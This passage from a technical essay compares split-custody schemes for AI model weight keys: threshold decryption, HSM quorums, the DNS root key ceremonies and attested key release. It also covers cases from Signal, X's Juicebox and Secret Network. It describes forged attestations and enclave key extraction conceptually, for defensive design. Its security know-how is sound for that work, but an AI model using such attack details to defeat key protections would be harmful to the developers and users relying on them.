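If holder 1 had sent 12 instead, the left side would be 81 and holder 2 could complain publicly.

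The same published values let anyone calculate g^sᵢ for each holder's final share. When a holder sends a partial decryption, it can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it used that share and reveals nothing else. The combiner discards any partial decryption without a valid proof and asks another holder. A cheater can then delay decryption only if too few honest holders remain, and everyone can see which holder to replace.

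Publishing these values weakens the guarantee somewhat, since they contain the secret in disguised form. In the toy example, anyone can try all seventeen exponents and find that 14 is 8⁵. With real numbers, finding the exponent would take today's computers far too long, but a large quantum computer could do it. Brandão and Peralta warn that holders who published elliptic-curve commitments to an AES-256 key would lose the cipher's protection against quantum computers. Other commitments hide the secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. For an ElGamal wrapping key, publishing these values reveals less, because the public key already exposes gˣ.

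### Refreshing the shares

A thief might steal one share this year and another next year. The holders can keep the thief from combining them by periodically replacing their shares without changing the key. Each holder picks a random polynomial whose constant term is zero and gives every holder, including itself, the polynomial's value at that holder's point. Each holder then adds the values it receives to its old share. The key stays the same because the constant terms added to it are all zero.

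Suppose the new polynomials add up to 7x. The old shares, 12, 8 and 4, become 2, 5 and 8. Holders 1 and 3 still get the right answer from their new shares: 10 × 2 + 8 × 8 = 84 ≡ 16. A thief with holder 1's old share and holder 3's new one gets 10 × 12 + 8 × 8 = 184 ≡ 14, which is wrong. The public key is unchanged, so all the wrapped data keys remain usable.

Refreshing the shares protects the key from outsiders who steal fewer than k shares between refreshes. It also depends on the holders deleting their old shares, since any k old shares from the same period can still recover the key, even ten years later.

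The same technique can move the key to new custodians or change k. However, a quorum of former custodians who kept their shares can still unwrap anything encrypted under the old public key. To exclude them, the new group has to generate a new wrapping key, and someone has to re-encrypt the weights under a new data key. Even then, the former custodians could decrypt any old copy of the encrypted weights they found along with its wrapped key.

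### Why the wrapping key is easier to split than the data key

Partial decryptions can be combined because multiplying powers adds their exponents. The designers of AES deliberately avoided this kind of structure. AES-256 puts every 16-byte block through 14 rounds, each of which includes 16 table lookups that do not preserve addition. Holders with shares of an AES key would have to do these lookups by secure multi-party computation, exchanging messages throughout. A terabyte of weights has 62.5 billion blocks, so decrypting it this way would take about 14 trillion joint lookups.

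A group could more realistically use a split AES key to wrap the data key, which is only two blocks long. The split key is easy to create because, according to Brandão and Peralta, the holders only need shares of a random value. But the holders would have to run the joint computation to wrap a data key as well as to unwrap it. With a public wrapping key, anyone can wrap a new data key without the holders' help, and only unwrapping requires a quorum.

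Whichever method the holders use to unwrap the data key, somebody receives it. Desmedt and Slinko describe a "trusted combiner" who turns the holders' partial results into the message, and they see no way to do without one. If the combiner is an ordinary server belonging to the developer, the developer can save the 32-byte data key and never ask the holders again. Their approval then lasts for as long as anyone has a copy of the weights encrypted under that key. The holders can encrypt their answers to a particular recipient, so that anyone relaying them learns nothing, but that recipient needs to be something like an attested TEE.

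Distributed generation of the wrapping key also does not constrain a developer that created the data key on its own computer and may have kept a copy.

### Threshold standards in 2026

Threshold decryption with elliptic curves is mature, but no NIST standard covers it. NIST lists five publications from its threshold cryptography project, starting in 2019: three reports, a bulletin and a draft. The newest report, by Brandão and Peralta, invites teams to submit schemes for public study. Each submission must include open-source code, performance measurements and a proof that the scheme stays secure when some participants actively cheat. Teams don't have to include a way to refresh shares, but they must discuss how they could add one.

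NIST received 60 preview entries in three rounds, the last of which ended with talks in October 2026. Forty include signature schemes, but only seven include public-key encryption, the kind a wrapping key needs. Complete submissions were originally due on 19 October, but NIST later said it would confirm the deadlines after the final talks. It planned a first report for around 2027 to inform later decisions about recommendations, so a standard is probably years away.

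The bigger difficulty is post-quantum encryption. Someone with a quantum computer able to break elliptic curves could unwrap every data key without any custodian's help. Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to disallow elliptic-curve encryption by 2035, except perhaps in combination with a post-quantum scheme. The obvious replacement, ML-KEM, is hard to split. To protect against altered ciphertexts, the recipient re-encrypts the recovered message and compares the result with the ciphertext that arrived, which involves hashing secret values. One machine can do this almost instantly, but holders who must keep those values from each other have to compute the hashes jointly. Brandão and Peralta call threshold ML-KEM "impractically expensive".

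Researchers are therefore working on the simpler scheme underneath it, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Its decryption is close to plain addition and multiplication, so partial decryptions are easy to compute, but each one would leak a little about the holder's share unless the holder added random noise. Too much noise makes the ciphertexts very large. *Proving Threshold Regev PKE from Adaptive Hint-MLWE* (Hwang, Katsumata and colleagues, August 2026) reports that the basic method had hardly changed in over a decade, and that nobody had proved it secure while keeping the numbers reasonably small, letting each holder answer without talking to the others, and staying compatible with CCA security, all at once. The paper gives the first such proof, which applies to Regev's scheme rather than to ML-KEM as NIST standardised it.

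Another approach is to design a new scheme for splitting from the start. *IND-CCA Lattice Threshold KEM under 30 KiB* (Boudgoust, Lapiha and colleagues, 2026) cuts the ciphertext from an earlier design's 540 KiB to just under 30 KiB, for a threshold of 32 holders. That is still about twenty times the size of ML-KEM's largest ciphertext. It would be a nuisance on every web connection, but it hardly matters beside a terabyte of weights. Boudgoust and colleagues corrected their parameters after finding that the original ones fell short of the claimed security, which is a good reason to let others examine the scheme before trusting it with anything valuable. *Amber Preview* (Lapiha, 2026) introduces a family of schemes of this kind for the NIST call.

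Threshold signatures are more developed. *Mithril* (Niot, 2026) presents an efficient way for several parties to sign jointly with ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard, and two other teams have submitted threshold versions of it. These schemes would suit approvers who want to put a single standard signature on a new measurement, but they cannot be used to unwrap a key.

A simpler way for a developer to get post-quantum protection now is to split the data key itself with Shamir's scheme and encrypt each share to one custodian's ordinary ML-KEM key. When enough custodians approve a request, each decrypts its share and re-encrypts it to the recipient, who combines the shares to recover the data key. The recipient would also get the data key under threshold decryption, so this adds little risk. The main drawback is that the group cannot refresh old copies of the encrypted shares, because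 the original custodians can still decrypt them. A thief who collects k custodians' private keys over several years can therefore decrypt enough old shares to recover the data key.

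## Approval quorums in hardware security modules

Custodians can also impose a quorum by keeping the wrapping key whole inside an HSM that requires several approvals to act. This avoids threshold cryptography, and companies can already buy such HSMs. But the protection depends on the device counting approvals correctly, and buyers may assume it requires a quorum for more actions than it does.

### Administering, restoring and using

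An HSM can require a quorum for three quite different actions:

- administering the device, which includes creating users and changing what they may do;
- restoring a backup, which loads the keys into a new device after the old one fails;
- using a key, for example to unwrap a data key.

Suppose a developer's HSM requires three of five executives to approve changing its users or restoring a backup, but lets the developer's key release service unwrap data keys at any time with its own login. Anyone who controls the service or steals its login can then decrypt the weights alone, without the executives' approval or knowledge. A vendor could still truthfully say that a quorum protects the HSM, because the quorum does cover user changes and backup restores.

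A quorum on key use matters most for protecting the weights, but it provides little protection unless other operations, such as creating users and restoring backups, also require quorums. Otherwise, an administrator acting alone could create three approvers, and someone acting alone could restore a backup of the key to a second HSM and become its administrator.

Companies have a good reason to exempt everyday key use from quorum approval. A developer with 1,000 inference machines that each restart once a month needs about 33 key releases a day, and gathering three cardholders in a room for each release would be impractical.

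### Azure Managed HSM

Azure Managed HSM is Microsoft's premium key service, and it can enforce the release rules described earlier. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* explains how it sets up a customer's "pool":

1. Azure picks three servers in different racks. Each contains an HSM adapter from the chip company Marvell, which can hold dozens of isolated partitions.
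2. On each server, Microsoft's service code starts inside an Intel SGX enclave, a TEE that protects a single program. The enclave wipes a partition and sets random login credentials for it, which no person receives.
3. The first enclave creates an owner key for the pool. It sends this key to the other two over an attested connection, along with the key that encrypts the service's stored data. The three HSMs then agree on a further key that the service code cannot read.
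4. Each enclave saves its secrets to disk, encrypted under a key that depends on both the individual processor and Microsoft's code-signing key.

If one or two instances fail, Azure starts replacements, which get their secrets from the instances still running. Nobody has to approve this. If all three fail at once, the saved secrets are useless because no other processor can decrypt them.

The quorum is needed for recovery. Before the pool goes live, the customer must download a package called the security domain, which contains the owner key, the partition credentials, the HSMs' shared key and an initial backup. The customer supplies several RSA public keys and chooses how many of the matching private keys recovery will require. The enclave encrypts the package, splits the encryption key using Shamir's scheme, and encrypts each share with one of the public keys. To recover, the customer creates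 an empty pool, uploads the package and presents the required number of private keys.

Most customers will never do this, and the quorum has no part in daily decryption. Azure cannot tell whether five RSA keys belong to five people or to one. A developer that wants outside custodians should have each of them generate a key pair on their own equipment. Any group of these custodians large enough to recover the pool could presumably rebuild it under administrators they chose, if they also had the package.

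For everyday use, the pool relies on local access rules. According to Microsoft, employees the customer names as administrators can set these rules, as can anyone with the Global Administrator role in the customer's account on Entra, Microsoft's login system. Microsoft describes no requirement for a second approval, so one administrator can apparently give their own account permission to unwrap the data key.

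| Party | How it could get the data key | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| One of the customer's administrators | Grants their own account permission to unwrap | Company rules and logs |
| A program with that permission | Asks the HSM | Nothing |
| Microsoft | Signs service code that misuses the HSM credentials, or issues a login in an administrator's name | Its internal controls |
| Intel | Vouches for a false enclave, which joins the pool as a replacement | It would also need access to Azure's network and a suitable HSM |
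| Marvell | Signs firmware that exports keys | Microsoft would have to install it |

Microsoft says that none of its personnel can access customers' keys, even with physical access to the machines. This is plausible for an ordinary employee, though the attacks that extracted signing keys from SGX machines in 2025 have weakened the claim about physical access. The company itself might still be able to obtain customers' keys, because the enclaves accept any code with the right Microsoft signature, and a new version on the same processor can decrypt what the old version saved. Microsoft needs this to install updates, but as with any rule that names a signer, whoever controls the signing key can decide which code is accepted. Microsoft's code-signing key is kept in the same system as the Windows signing key. The Managed HSM team controls it and no other Azure team may use it, which protects customers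 from the rest of Azure but not from an order to that team.

The login system gives Microsoft a second way in. In 2023, hackers with a stolen Microsoft signing key forged login tokens and read US government email. The attack did not involve Managed HSM, but if a pool relies on Entra to identify its administrators, its security depends on whoever can sign Entra's tokens.

Outsiders can check part of the arrangement. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* describes a script that checks a signed statement about a key against certificates from Marvell and Microsoft. A custodian could use the script to confirm that the developer's wrapping key is in an HSM and to read the key's attributes. But the list of people who may use the key is kept separately, in access rules that an administrator can change after the check.

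Microsoft is also building a small HSM of its own design into every new Azure server. The device keeps keys out of the server's memory while programs use them. Microsoft has published the firmware and an outside audit report, so customers no longer have to take its word for what the device does. Microsoft mentions no quorum for the device, and requiring one would make little sense because the device is meant to serve local programs all day.

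### Products with a quorum on use

Amazon's CloudHSM service rents out whole HSMs. A customer can require several users to sign a one-time token before an administrator creates or deletes users. The customer can also set a quorum on an individual key, so that using it to unwrap something takes several signatures. This is close to what split custody requires, and approvers can sign from wherever they are, but few developers would want to collect signatures every time a server restarts.

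Thales and Entrust sell HSMs that customers run themselves, and both companies' HSMs can divide a credential among physical tokens. Thales' Luna HSMs use separate tokens for administering the device, opening the partition that contains the keys, and copying keys to another device. Each of these tasks can require several token holders. Entrust's nShield HSMs use administrator cards, which customers need to set up a replacement HSM, and operator cards, which load particular keys.

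In both ranges, the tokens normally open a session rather than approve a single decryption. After the holders present their tokens, a Luna device can accept just a password from a program. An nShield customer can choose whether a key remains available after someone removes the last operator card. If three custodians open a session on Monday and leave, a program may be able to unwrap every data key until the device next loses power.

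| Product | Administration | Restoring a backup | Using a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Managed HSM | One administrator | Quorum of RSA keys | Any account with permission |
| AWS CloudHSM | Optional quorum | No separate quorum | Optional quorum on individual keys |
| Thales Luna | Optional quorum | Optional quorum | Optional quorum to open a session |
| Entrust nShield | Quorum of administrator cards | The same cards | Optional quorum to load the key |

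Custodians who want to approve each decryption on a Luna or nShield device must therefore stay until the work is finished and see the session closed. The custodians of the DNS root zone's key-signing key do this about four times a year.

### How the DNS root key works

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Its top level is the root zone, a file that lists the servers responsible for .org, .com and every other ending. Digital signatures let computers check that the file is genuine, and those signatures depend on one key, the key signing key (KSK). The non-profit ICANN is responsible for the KSK through an affiliate that performs the IANA functions. The company Verisign maintains the root zone.

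ICANN has two sites for the key. *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, by IANA's head, Kim Davies, places them in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. An ordinary signing ceremony at either site goes roughly as follows.

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends a file with the public keys it wants to use in the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).
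2. Two designated people together open the secure room. Slides from RIPE (2020), the European internet registry, describe two safes inside. One contains the HSM and has seismic sensors. The other contains safe deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate it.
3. Each box belongs to one crypto officer, an outside volunteer. It takes two keys to open, the officer's and the ceremony administrator's, as one officer explained in an email, Eklund-Löwinder (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*.
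4. Three of the site's seven officers have their cards inserted, one at a time. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN for every card at 11223344, so the PIN protects nothing.
5. The HSM signs Verisign's keys. At least three officers must remain in the room for as long as the device is active.

Verisign then signs the root zone with its own keys for three months without any crypto officer taking part. The quorum authorises a quarter's work at a time, so an infrequent ceremony can support a system that runs continuously. A custodian group could likewise approve key releases to a developer's servers one quarter at a time. However, decrypted weights never expire, whereas IANA's policy limits each signature's validity to 21 days.

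A second group, the seven recovery key share holders, exists for disasters, when any five of them can decrypt a backup of the KSK. Unlike the officers, they keep the smart cards themselves. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires them to prove each year that they still have the card, bring it in every five years for testing or replacement, and be able to reach a site on about 48 to 72 hours' notice. The higher threshold seems sensible, since cards in private homes and offices are easier to steal than cards in a guarded safe.

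IANA gives each site two backup copies of the encrypted key, on smart cards or, for its newer Luna HSMs, on separate backup devices. Trusted staff carry them in sealed bags. If anyone loses track of a bag on the way, IANA must treat the key as compromised and may not put it into service.

None of the volunteers may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the fourteen current officers by name and country. Only one is listed under the United States, and the others' countries include Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Iceland. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, the volunteers are unpaid but can get travel support, and they pass a background check. IANA may retire an officer after five years but replaces at most one per ceremony for that reason, so the group changes slowly.

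The ceremonies are also unusually public. ICANN publishes the script, streams the event live and admits outside auditors. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) has separate roles for internal and external witnesses. IANA's *KSK Document Management Procedure* describes an annual third-party audit that compares the paperwork with what staff do.

### When the keyholders could not come

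On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony, staff upgrading a lock found that one of the safes would not open. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. Drilling took about 20 hours over two days, partly because it set off the lock's defences. Davies (2020) announced on a public mailing list that the safe was open and linked to the script and live stream. The ceremony took place four days late.

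COVID-19 then stopped the crypto officers from travelling to the April ceremony. Davies proposed holding it with about six staff and three officers' credentials. The officers could send in their keys beforehand, or staff could drill open the officers' boxes. Davies added that ICANN had designed the sites with staff-only ceremonies in mind. One reader, Myasoedov (2020), replied that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the model. Four volunteers handed their credentials to IANA staff and watched remotely. Staff used the HSM to sign nine months of keys instead of three so they could postpone the next ceremony.

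IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) still allows staff to proceed without the officers. If the officers are unavailable and the signatures would otherwise expire, staff may film themselves drilling open the boxes that hold the cards, and then sign. The operator can physically use the KSK alone because the HSM and the cards are both on the premises, the PIN is public, and the officers take home only the keys to the boxes. The recovery share holders do not prevent this, because nobody needs the backup while a working HSM has the key.

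I would call this the right choice for the DNS if the alternative were letting the root's signatures lapse, but a developer should not copy it for weights. As with website certificates, somebody may notice a false DNS signature and the operator can replace the key, but decrypted weights can't be recalled, even if the drilling was filmed. Custodians of a wrapping key should take the cards themselves with them, as the recovery share holders do, and the developer has to accept that a pandemic could then take its model offline.

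*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, one of several options that the US government published in 2008, was a stricter plan for the root. It would have divided operation of the KSK among several organisations, each with its own share of the key. Today the KSK has a single operator, although ICANN's volunteers are independent of it.

### The 2026 key change

On 11 October 2026, ICANN replaced the KSK for the second time since 2010. The change shows how a quorum's key can outlast the device that holds it. IANA had generated a successor in April 2023 but never used it. ICANN explained in July 2026 that an upgrade to new HSMs had made a new key necessary. Officers generated that key, KSK-2024, in April 2024, nearly two and a half years before it took over. Most of that time was needed for computers around the world to add the key to those they trust. By July 2026, more than 95% of the computers that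 report their status had added it.

Four days after the change, ICANN said it had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, Japan's domain registry. To finish the change, IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone on 22 March, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists plans to delete the old key from the HSMs on 29 April, then introduce six new HSMs and generate KSK-2027 the next day.

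A developer could replace its wrapping key much faster, since only its own systems need to know the new one. But if the old HSM cannot transfer the key to a new HSM model, the custodians must unwrap and rewrap every data key. Whatever does the rewrapping handles the data keys unencrypted, so the custodians should decide beforehand where that will happen and who will watch. As with a split key, the old quorum can still authorize decryption of old copies until someone destroys the old HSM and its backups, as IANA does with its retired devices.

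### What a quorum does against a lone insider

A quorum is very effective against one bad employee. Suppose seven people have access to a key, and each has a 5% chance of being corrupt or under someone's threat. (The figure is invented, and the calculation treats the seven as independent.) If each of them can decrypt alone, the chance that at least one is a danger is

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%.

If decryption takes three of the seven, at least three have to be compromised. The chance of that is

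35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴ + 35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ + … ≈ 0.4%.

The same goes for stolen credentials, and a thief who needs three cards has three chances to be noticed.

In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for two authorised people to approve sensitive actions, especially those involving the most capable models or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with the highest of the draft's five levels of staff clearance. They want this dual authorisation enforced technically, either by splitting knowledge of the key or by a workflow that requires several approvals. They argue that private companies cannot vet staff well enough to rule out a spy, so security should not depend on any one person being trustworthy. The underlying US government control also advises organisations to consider rotating the duty, which makes it harder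 for two people to collude.

The draft lets each organisation decide which actions need two people. A company could therefore require two approvals to copy the weights but none for the service that loads them onto servers every day. An auditor should ask for the list of actions that need approval as well as the number of approvers.

The calculation above also fails when one person can influence all seven cardholders, which is normal inside a company. A chief executive can tell them to approve a decryption. Some may refuse, which has some value because it would slow the process and might become public. But the company usually owns the cards and keeps them in its safe, and it can dismiss anyone who refuses and give their card to someone else. A court order addressed to the company has much the same effect, because the cardholders act on its behalf.

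Even the DNS root has this problem with courts. Thirteen of its fourteen crypto officers are listed under countries other than the United States, but ICANN is a California corporation and both sites are in the US. A US court that could order ICANN to use the key would not need the officers' cooperation, because ICANN holds the boxes and could drill them open.

Giving some of the cards to separate organisations would change this, provided those organisations kept them. The dual-authorisation control in the SL5 draft does not require the cardholders to come from separate organisations, so two employees of the same developer can satisfy it.

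## Releasing a split key to attested machines

Cardholders are too slow to approve every server restart. An ordinary key release service is fast, but a single administrator controls it. A developer can avoid both problems by having several organisations each run a key release service that holds one share of the key. Each service checks machines automatically, and a machine can decrypt the weights only after k of the services accept its attestation.

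### The combined protocol

Suppose there are five custodians, and a machine needs answers from any three of them.

1. The custodians generate a wrapping key in shares, as described earlier, and publish its public half.
2. A machine generates a data key inside its TEE, encrypts the weights, wraps the data key with the custodians' public key, and erases its own copy.
3. Each custodian reviews the program that will run the model and writes a release rule on its own server.
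4. Later, a machine starts that program and gets a nonce from each custodian. The program generates a one-time key pair and puts a hash of the public half and all five nonces into the hardware's report.
5. The machine sends every custodian the processor's report, the GPU's report and the wrapped data key.
6. Each custodian checks the reports with its own verifier and compares the measurements with its own copy of the rule.
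7. If the machine passes, the custodian uses its share to calculate a partial decryption, encrypts the result to the one-time public key, and sends it back.
8. The machine combines the first three valid answers inside the TEE, which gives it the data key, and decrypts the weights.

The custodians could send their shares of the wrapping key in step 7 instead of partial decryptions, but the first machine to collect three shares could then unwrap the data key of every later model.

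At least one company has already switched to having its servers generate its key jointly, in shares. Reclaim Protocol, a service for proving facts about online accounts, used to generate the key itself and hand out the shares. According to its *OPRF Security Enhancements*, it switched because a powerful adversary could have forced it to give up the key, for example through the courts.

| What happens | One key release service | Five custodians, any three can release |
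|---|---|---|
| An administrator copies the stored key | The administrator can unwrap the data key | The administrator has one useless share |
| An administrator loosens the rule | Any machine they choose gets the key | The machine gets one answer and needs two more |
| A service goes offline | No new machine can start | The other four carry on |
| Somebody forges an attestation | The forger gets the key | The forger gets the key |

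Withdrawing approval also becomes a joint decision. If one custodian removes a vulnerable program from its list, the program can still get answers from the other four. Blocking it takes n − k + 1 custodians, which is three here. The custodians can speed this up by agreeing to honour a signed withdrawal from any one of them.

### One forged report convinces every custodian

Splitting the key gives no protection against a forged attestation, because all five custodians check the same report against the same chip maker's certificates. An attacker who has extracted a processor's signing key, as researchers did in 2025, can collect the five nonces, generate the one-time key pair on an ordinary computer, and sign a report with the approved measurement. Every custodian then sends the attacker a partial decryption. The chip maker could also forge such a report, without needing to extract a key.

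The quorum arithmetic in the previous section doesn't apply here. Three of seven cardholders are unlikely to be corrupt at once if each decides independently, but custodians who trust the same chip maker will fail together if its attestation is compromised.

The custodians may also share a verifier without noticing. Red Hat's version of Trustee sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's cloud service, and an Azure release rule relies on a token from Microsoft's. If all five custodians use the same service, whoever controls it can make them all accept a false machine. Running separate verifiers removes that risk and limits the damage from a bug in any one of them.

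Custodians can demand evidence that is harder to fake, such as a chip ID on a list that someone compiled by inspecting the servers. At least three of the five custodians have to insist on this check, because otherwise a forger can get the three answers needed from the others.

### Signal's three clouds

Messaging companies have built some of the closest working systems, though to protect their users' keys rather than model weights. Signal lets people who lose their phones recover a secret with a short PIN. Because a short PIN is easy to guess, the servers must limit the number of attempts, and Signal's staff should be unable to remove the limit.

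*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes Signal's SVR3, which divides key recovery among Intel SGX machines at Microsoft, AMD SEV-SNP machines at Google, and Nitro enclaves at Amazon. Recovery requires all three, so an attacker who breaks two of the clouds and their TEEs still can't recover the secret. An attacker who breaks all three still has to guess the PIN. By July 2024, an early version was serving millions of users, and Signal was still rolling out the rest.

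Contacting several attested services in different clouds is quick and cheap. Storing a secret took 365 milliseconds on average, and recovering it took almost as long. Attestation took about 30% of that time, and waiting for the servers to respond took most of the rest. A test system for 10 million users cost $2,110 a month, or about a quarter of a cent per user per year.

In SVR3, attestation runs in the opposite direction from the combined protocol. The user's phone checks the servers that hold the pieces, and the user proves their identity with a text-message code and the PIN. Custodians of weights could borrow from SVR3 by keeping their shares in different makes of TEE, so that one hardware flaw would not expose enough shares to rebuild the key. But the machine that runs the model still receives the whole data key, so a flaw in that machine's TEE is enough to expose it.

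Signal keeps all the recovery data in protected memory, because a malicious host could otherwise restore an old disk file and reset the count of PIN attempts. Rebooting a server therefore erases its data. Signal runs several copies in different places. When a processor needs new microcode, Signal starts patched servers, lets them copy the data, and shuts down the old ones. If every copy in one cloud failed, most users' phones would still have the secret and could store it again, as with Apple's password backups. Custodians of weights who lost three of their five shares would have no other copy of the key to restore from.

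Server software updates are also slow by design. An SVR3 server shares data only with servers that have the same measurement, so Signal can't install a new version that reads the old version's secrets. Instead, an updated app recovers the secret from the old servers and stores it on the new ones. App updates take about 90 days to reach all users, so Signal has to run both sets of servers in the meantime.

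Signal operates all three sets of servers. Connell and colleagues explain that reliable outside organisations are difficult and expensive to find, so they divided trust among types of hardware instead. In *Kintsugi*, Ma and Kleppmann (2025) criticise existing recovery systems, including Signal's, for relying on servers that one provider administers, and propose spreading recovery over independent servers or users' own devices. I think Ma and Kleppmann's argument is stronger for weights. Signal's users can inspect the open-source app that decides which servers to trust, but an AI developer that ran all the share servers and wrote all their release rules would be trusting only itself.

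### Juicebox and other split-key products

Juicebox, an open-source protocol with a similar purpose, splits a user's secret among several servers, called realms. Its designers meant different organisations to run them. X, formerly Twitter, uses Juicebox for encrypted chat. In *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that X appeared to run every realm itself, probably in ordinary software. In that case, X's administrators could probably recover users' keys. An engineering lead at X replied that some of the devices were HSMs, but X had published nothing that let outsiders confirm this.

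X has since documented its setup in its *Cryptography primer*. According to the primer, recovery takes shares from two of three realms. Two of the realms are in HSMs, so recovery always involves at least one HSM, which deletes its share after 20 wrong passcodes. X acknowledges that it runs all three realms, "so isolation alone would not mean much", and relies on the hardware to restrain its own administrators. It says it has published the HSM software and a record of the ceremony for setting up the devices.

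A group of AI custodians should be wary of adopting Juicebox's code as it stands. Nora Trapp, who designed the protocol, told Green that the project had shut down more than a year earlier and that nobody was actively maintaining the code. Trapp had also recently warned companies against letting one provider control all the servers.

Station70, which sells a backup service, combines shares inside a TEE much as the protocol above does. In its *3 of 3 trusted recovery*, the customer has one share, an HSM protects another, and a cloud key service controls the third. After a quorum of the customer's staff approves, an Amazon Nitro Enclave combines the three shares and re-encrypts the backup to the customer. The customer can veto a recovery by withholding its share. But if Amazon vouched for a false enclave, that enclave could receive the customer's share during a recovery the customer had properly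 approved.

### Secret Network's master key

Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, shows the risk of giving every machine the whole secret. Each node (a computer that helps run the network) kept the same master secret, the "consensus seed", inside an Intel SGX enclave. In 2022, academic researchers extracted it. One of them, Andrew Miller, told The Block that they "ended up finding the master decryption key for the whole network" (*Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability*, 2022).

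*How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes the attack. The researchers bought a computer with a processor known to be vulnerable, followed the public instructions for joining the network, and received an encrypted copy of the seed. They then used the vulnerability to read the seed as the enclave decrypted it. With the seed, they could have decrypted every private transaction since the chain began. They say they destroyed the main network's keys after proving they had them.

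Intel had disclosed the flaw on 9 August 2022, but its attestation service kept accepting unpatched machines to give their owners time to update. Secret Network stopped admitting new machines on 4 October. Anyone who joined with a vulnerable PC in those eight weeks could have kept the encrypted seed and extracted it even years later. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. Changing the seed protects only transactions made after the change.

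A simple calculation shows how much copying a secret adds to the risk. Suppose each machine has a 1% chance of leaking what it holds, independently of the others. With 100 copies of a key, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With five shares, of which a thief needs three, it is about 0.001%.

Split custody offers less protection once the model is running, because a thousand inference machines may each hold the data key. In that respect, they are much more like Secret Network's nodes than like five custodians. Splitting the wrapping key protects it while the custodians hold it, but the least secure machine they approve can still leak the weights. Each custodian should therefore set its own minimum firmware version and reject vulnerable processors immediately, without waiting for the chip maker's service to reject them.

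Secret Network had a second such incident in 2025, when WireTap forged an attestation and got a fake enclave onto the test network, where the enclave could read confidential data. Secret Network responded by suspending new nodes, restricting the network to a list of trusted ones, and replacing the seed. It no longer accepted a valid attestation as sufficient proof, and planned to admit later nodes by a vote or if they ran in Microsoft's cloud.

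### A split key under a shared rule

After the 2022 attack, Phala, a rival network, pointed out that Secret Network's privacy had depended on its least secure node. Phala's engineers later built dstack, the project that records approved software on a blockchain. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes a key service that derives each application's keys from one root key and can store that root key in two ways.

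The simple version copies the root key to every node of the key service, after checking the node's attestation. The key survives as long as one node does, but, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, breaking into any node exposes it. The other version splits the root key among the nodes using Shamir's scheme, and the nodes can refresh their shares without changing any application's keys.

Not every dstack product apparently splits the root key yet. dstack-cloud's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees*, which covers deployments on Google's and Amazon's clouds, describes the root key as "currently a single point of trust" and lists splitting it as a future plan. This matters for AI because Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* mentions encrypting model weights as a common use of the keys on Amazon's enclaves. A developer considering the service should ask whether the version it would get splits the root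 key.

Splitting the root key also leaves the release rule in one place. Every node takes its list of approved programs from the same blockchain contracts, so whoever controls those contracts can loosen the rule for all the nodes. Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* recommends requiring at least two-thirds of the contract's signers to approve a change, followed by a delay, but says that enough colluding signers could still get malicious software approved. With the combined protocol, each of the five custodians keeps its own rule, so nobody can change them all from one place.

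### External key management

The big cloud companies offer external key management, which can sound like split custody. A customer keeps its wrapping key on hardware outside the cloud company's data centres, and the cloud company sends that hardware requests to unwrap data keys. Amazon and Google already had versions when Microsoft released a public preview for Azure Managed HSM in 2026.

Microsoft says the outside HSM can belong to the customer or to a trusted third party. Azure forwards each request to the HSM and receives the result, and the owner can disconnect the HSM at any time to stop further decryption. The preview covers stored data in Azure services that support customer-managed keys. Microsoft's service guarantee ends where Azure calls the outside system, so if that system fails, the customer has to fix it. Microsoft recommends the feature only to customers who are required to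 use it by regulation or contract, and considers its ordinary service more reliable.

This moves the wrapping key from one holder to another. If the developer owns the outside HSM, the developer can still unwrap the data key alone. A custodian that owns the HSM can also do this, and then needs only a copy of the encrypted weights to decrypt them. In either case, the cloud company receives the data key each time the HSM unwraps it.

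Amazon's version gives the outside holder less power. AWS encrypts the data key with its own key, and the outside system encrypts the result, so decryption requires both systems. This gives the holder a useful veto, but the decrypted data key goes back to AWS, where the customer's administrators decide who may use it. Google's version can include a reason with each request, which helps the holder decide whether to answer, although the reason comes from Google.

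External key management could still be used in a split arrangement. Microsoft publishes the interface and lets customers build their own system behind it, so that system could pass each request to several custodians and combine their partial answers. AWS would give such a system 250 milliseconds to respond, which is enough if the custodians' servers are fairly close together. However, the system that combines the answers would have the data key and would then pass it to the cloud. To match the combined protocol, the custodians would also need the requesting machine's attestation, and the answer would have to reach that machine encrypted to its one-time key.

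### Availability with five custodians

A custodian whose service works 99% of the time is unavailable for more than three and a half days a year. If machines need three of five such custodians, a release fails only when at least three are down together. Assuming that their failures are independent, the chance of that is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001.

So at least three are available about 99.999% of the time. If machines need all five, the figure is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%.

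| Custodians required | Key available | Expected downtime per year | How many could decrypt together | How many could block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 99% | 3.7 days | 1 | 1 |
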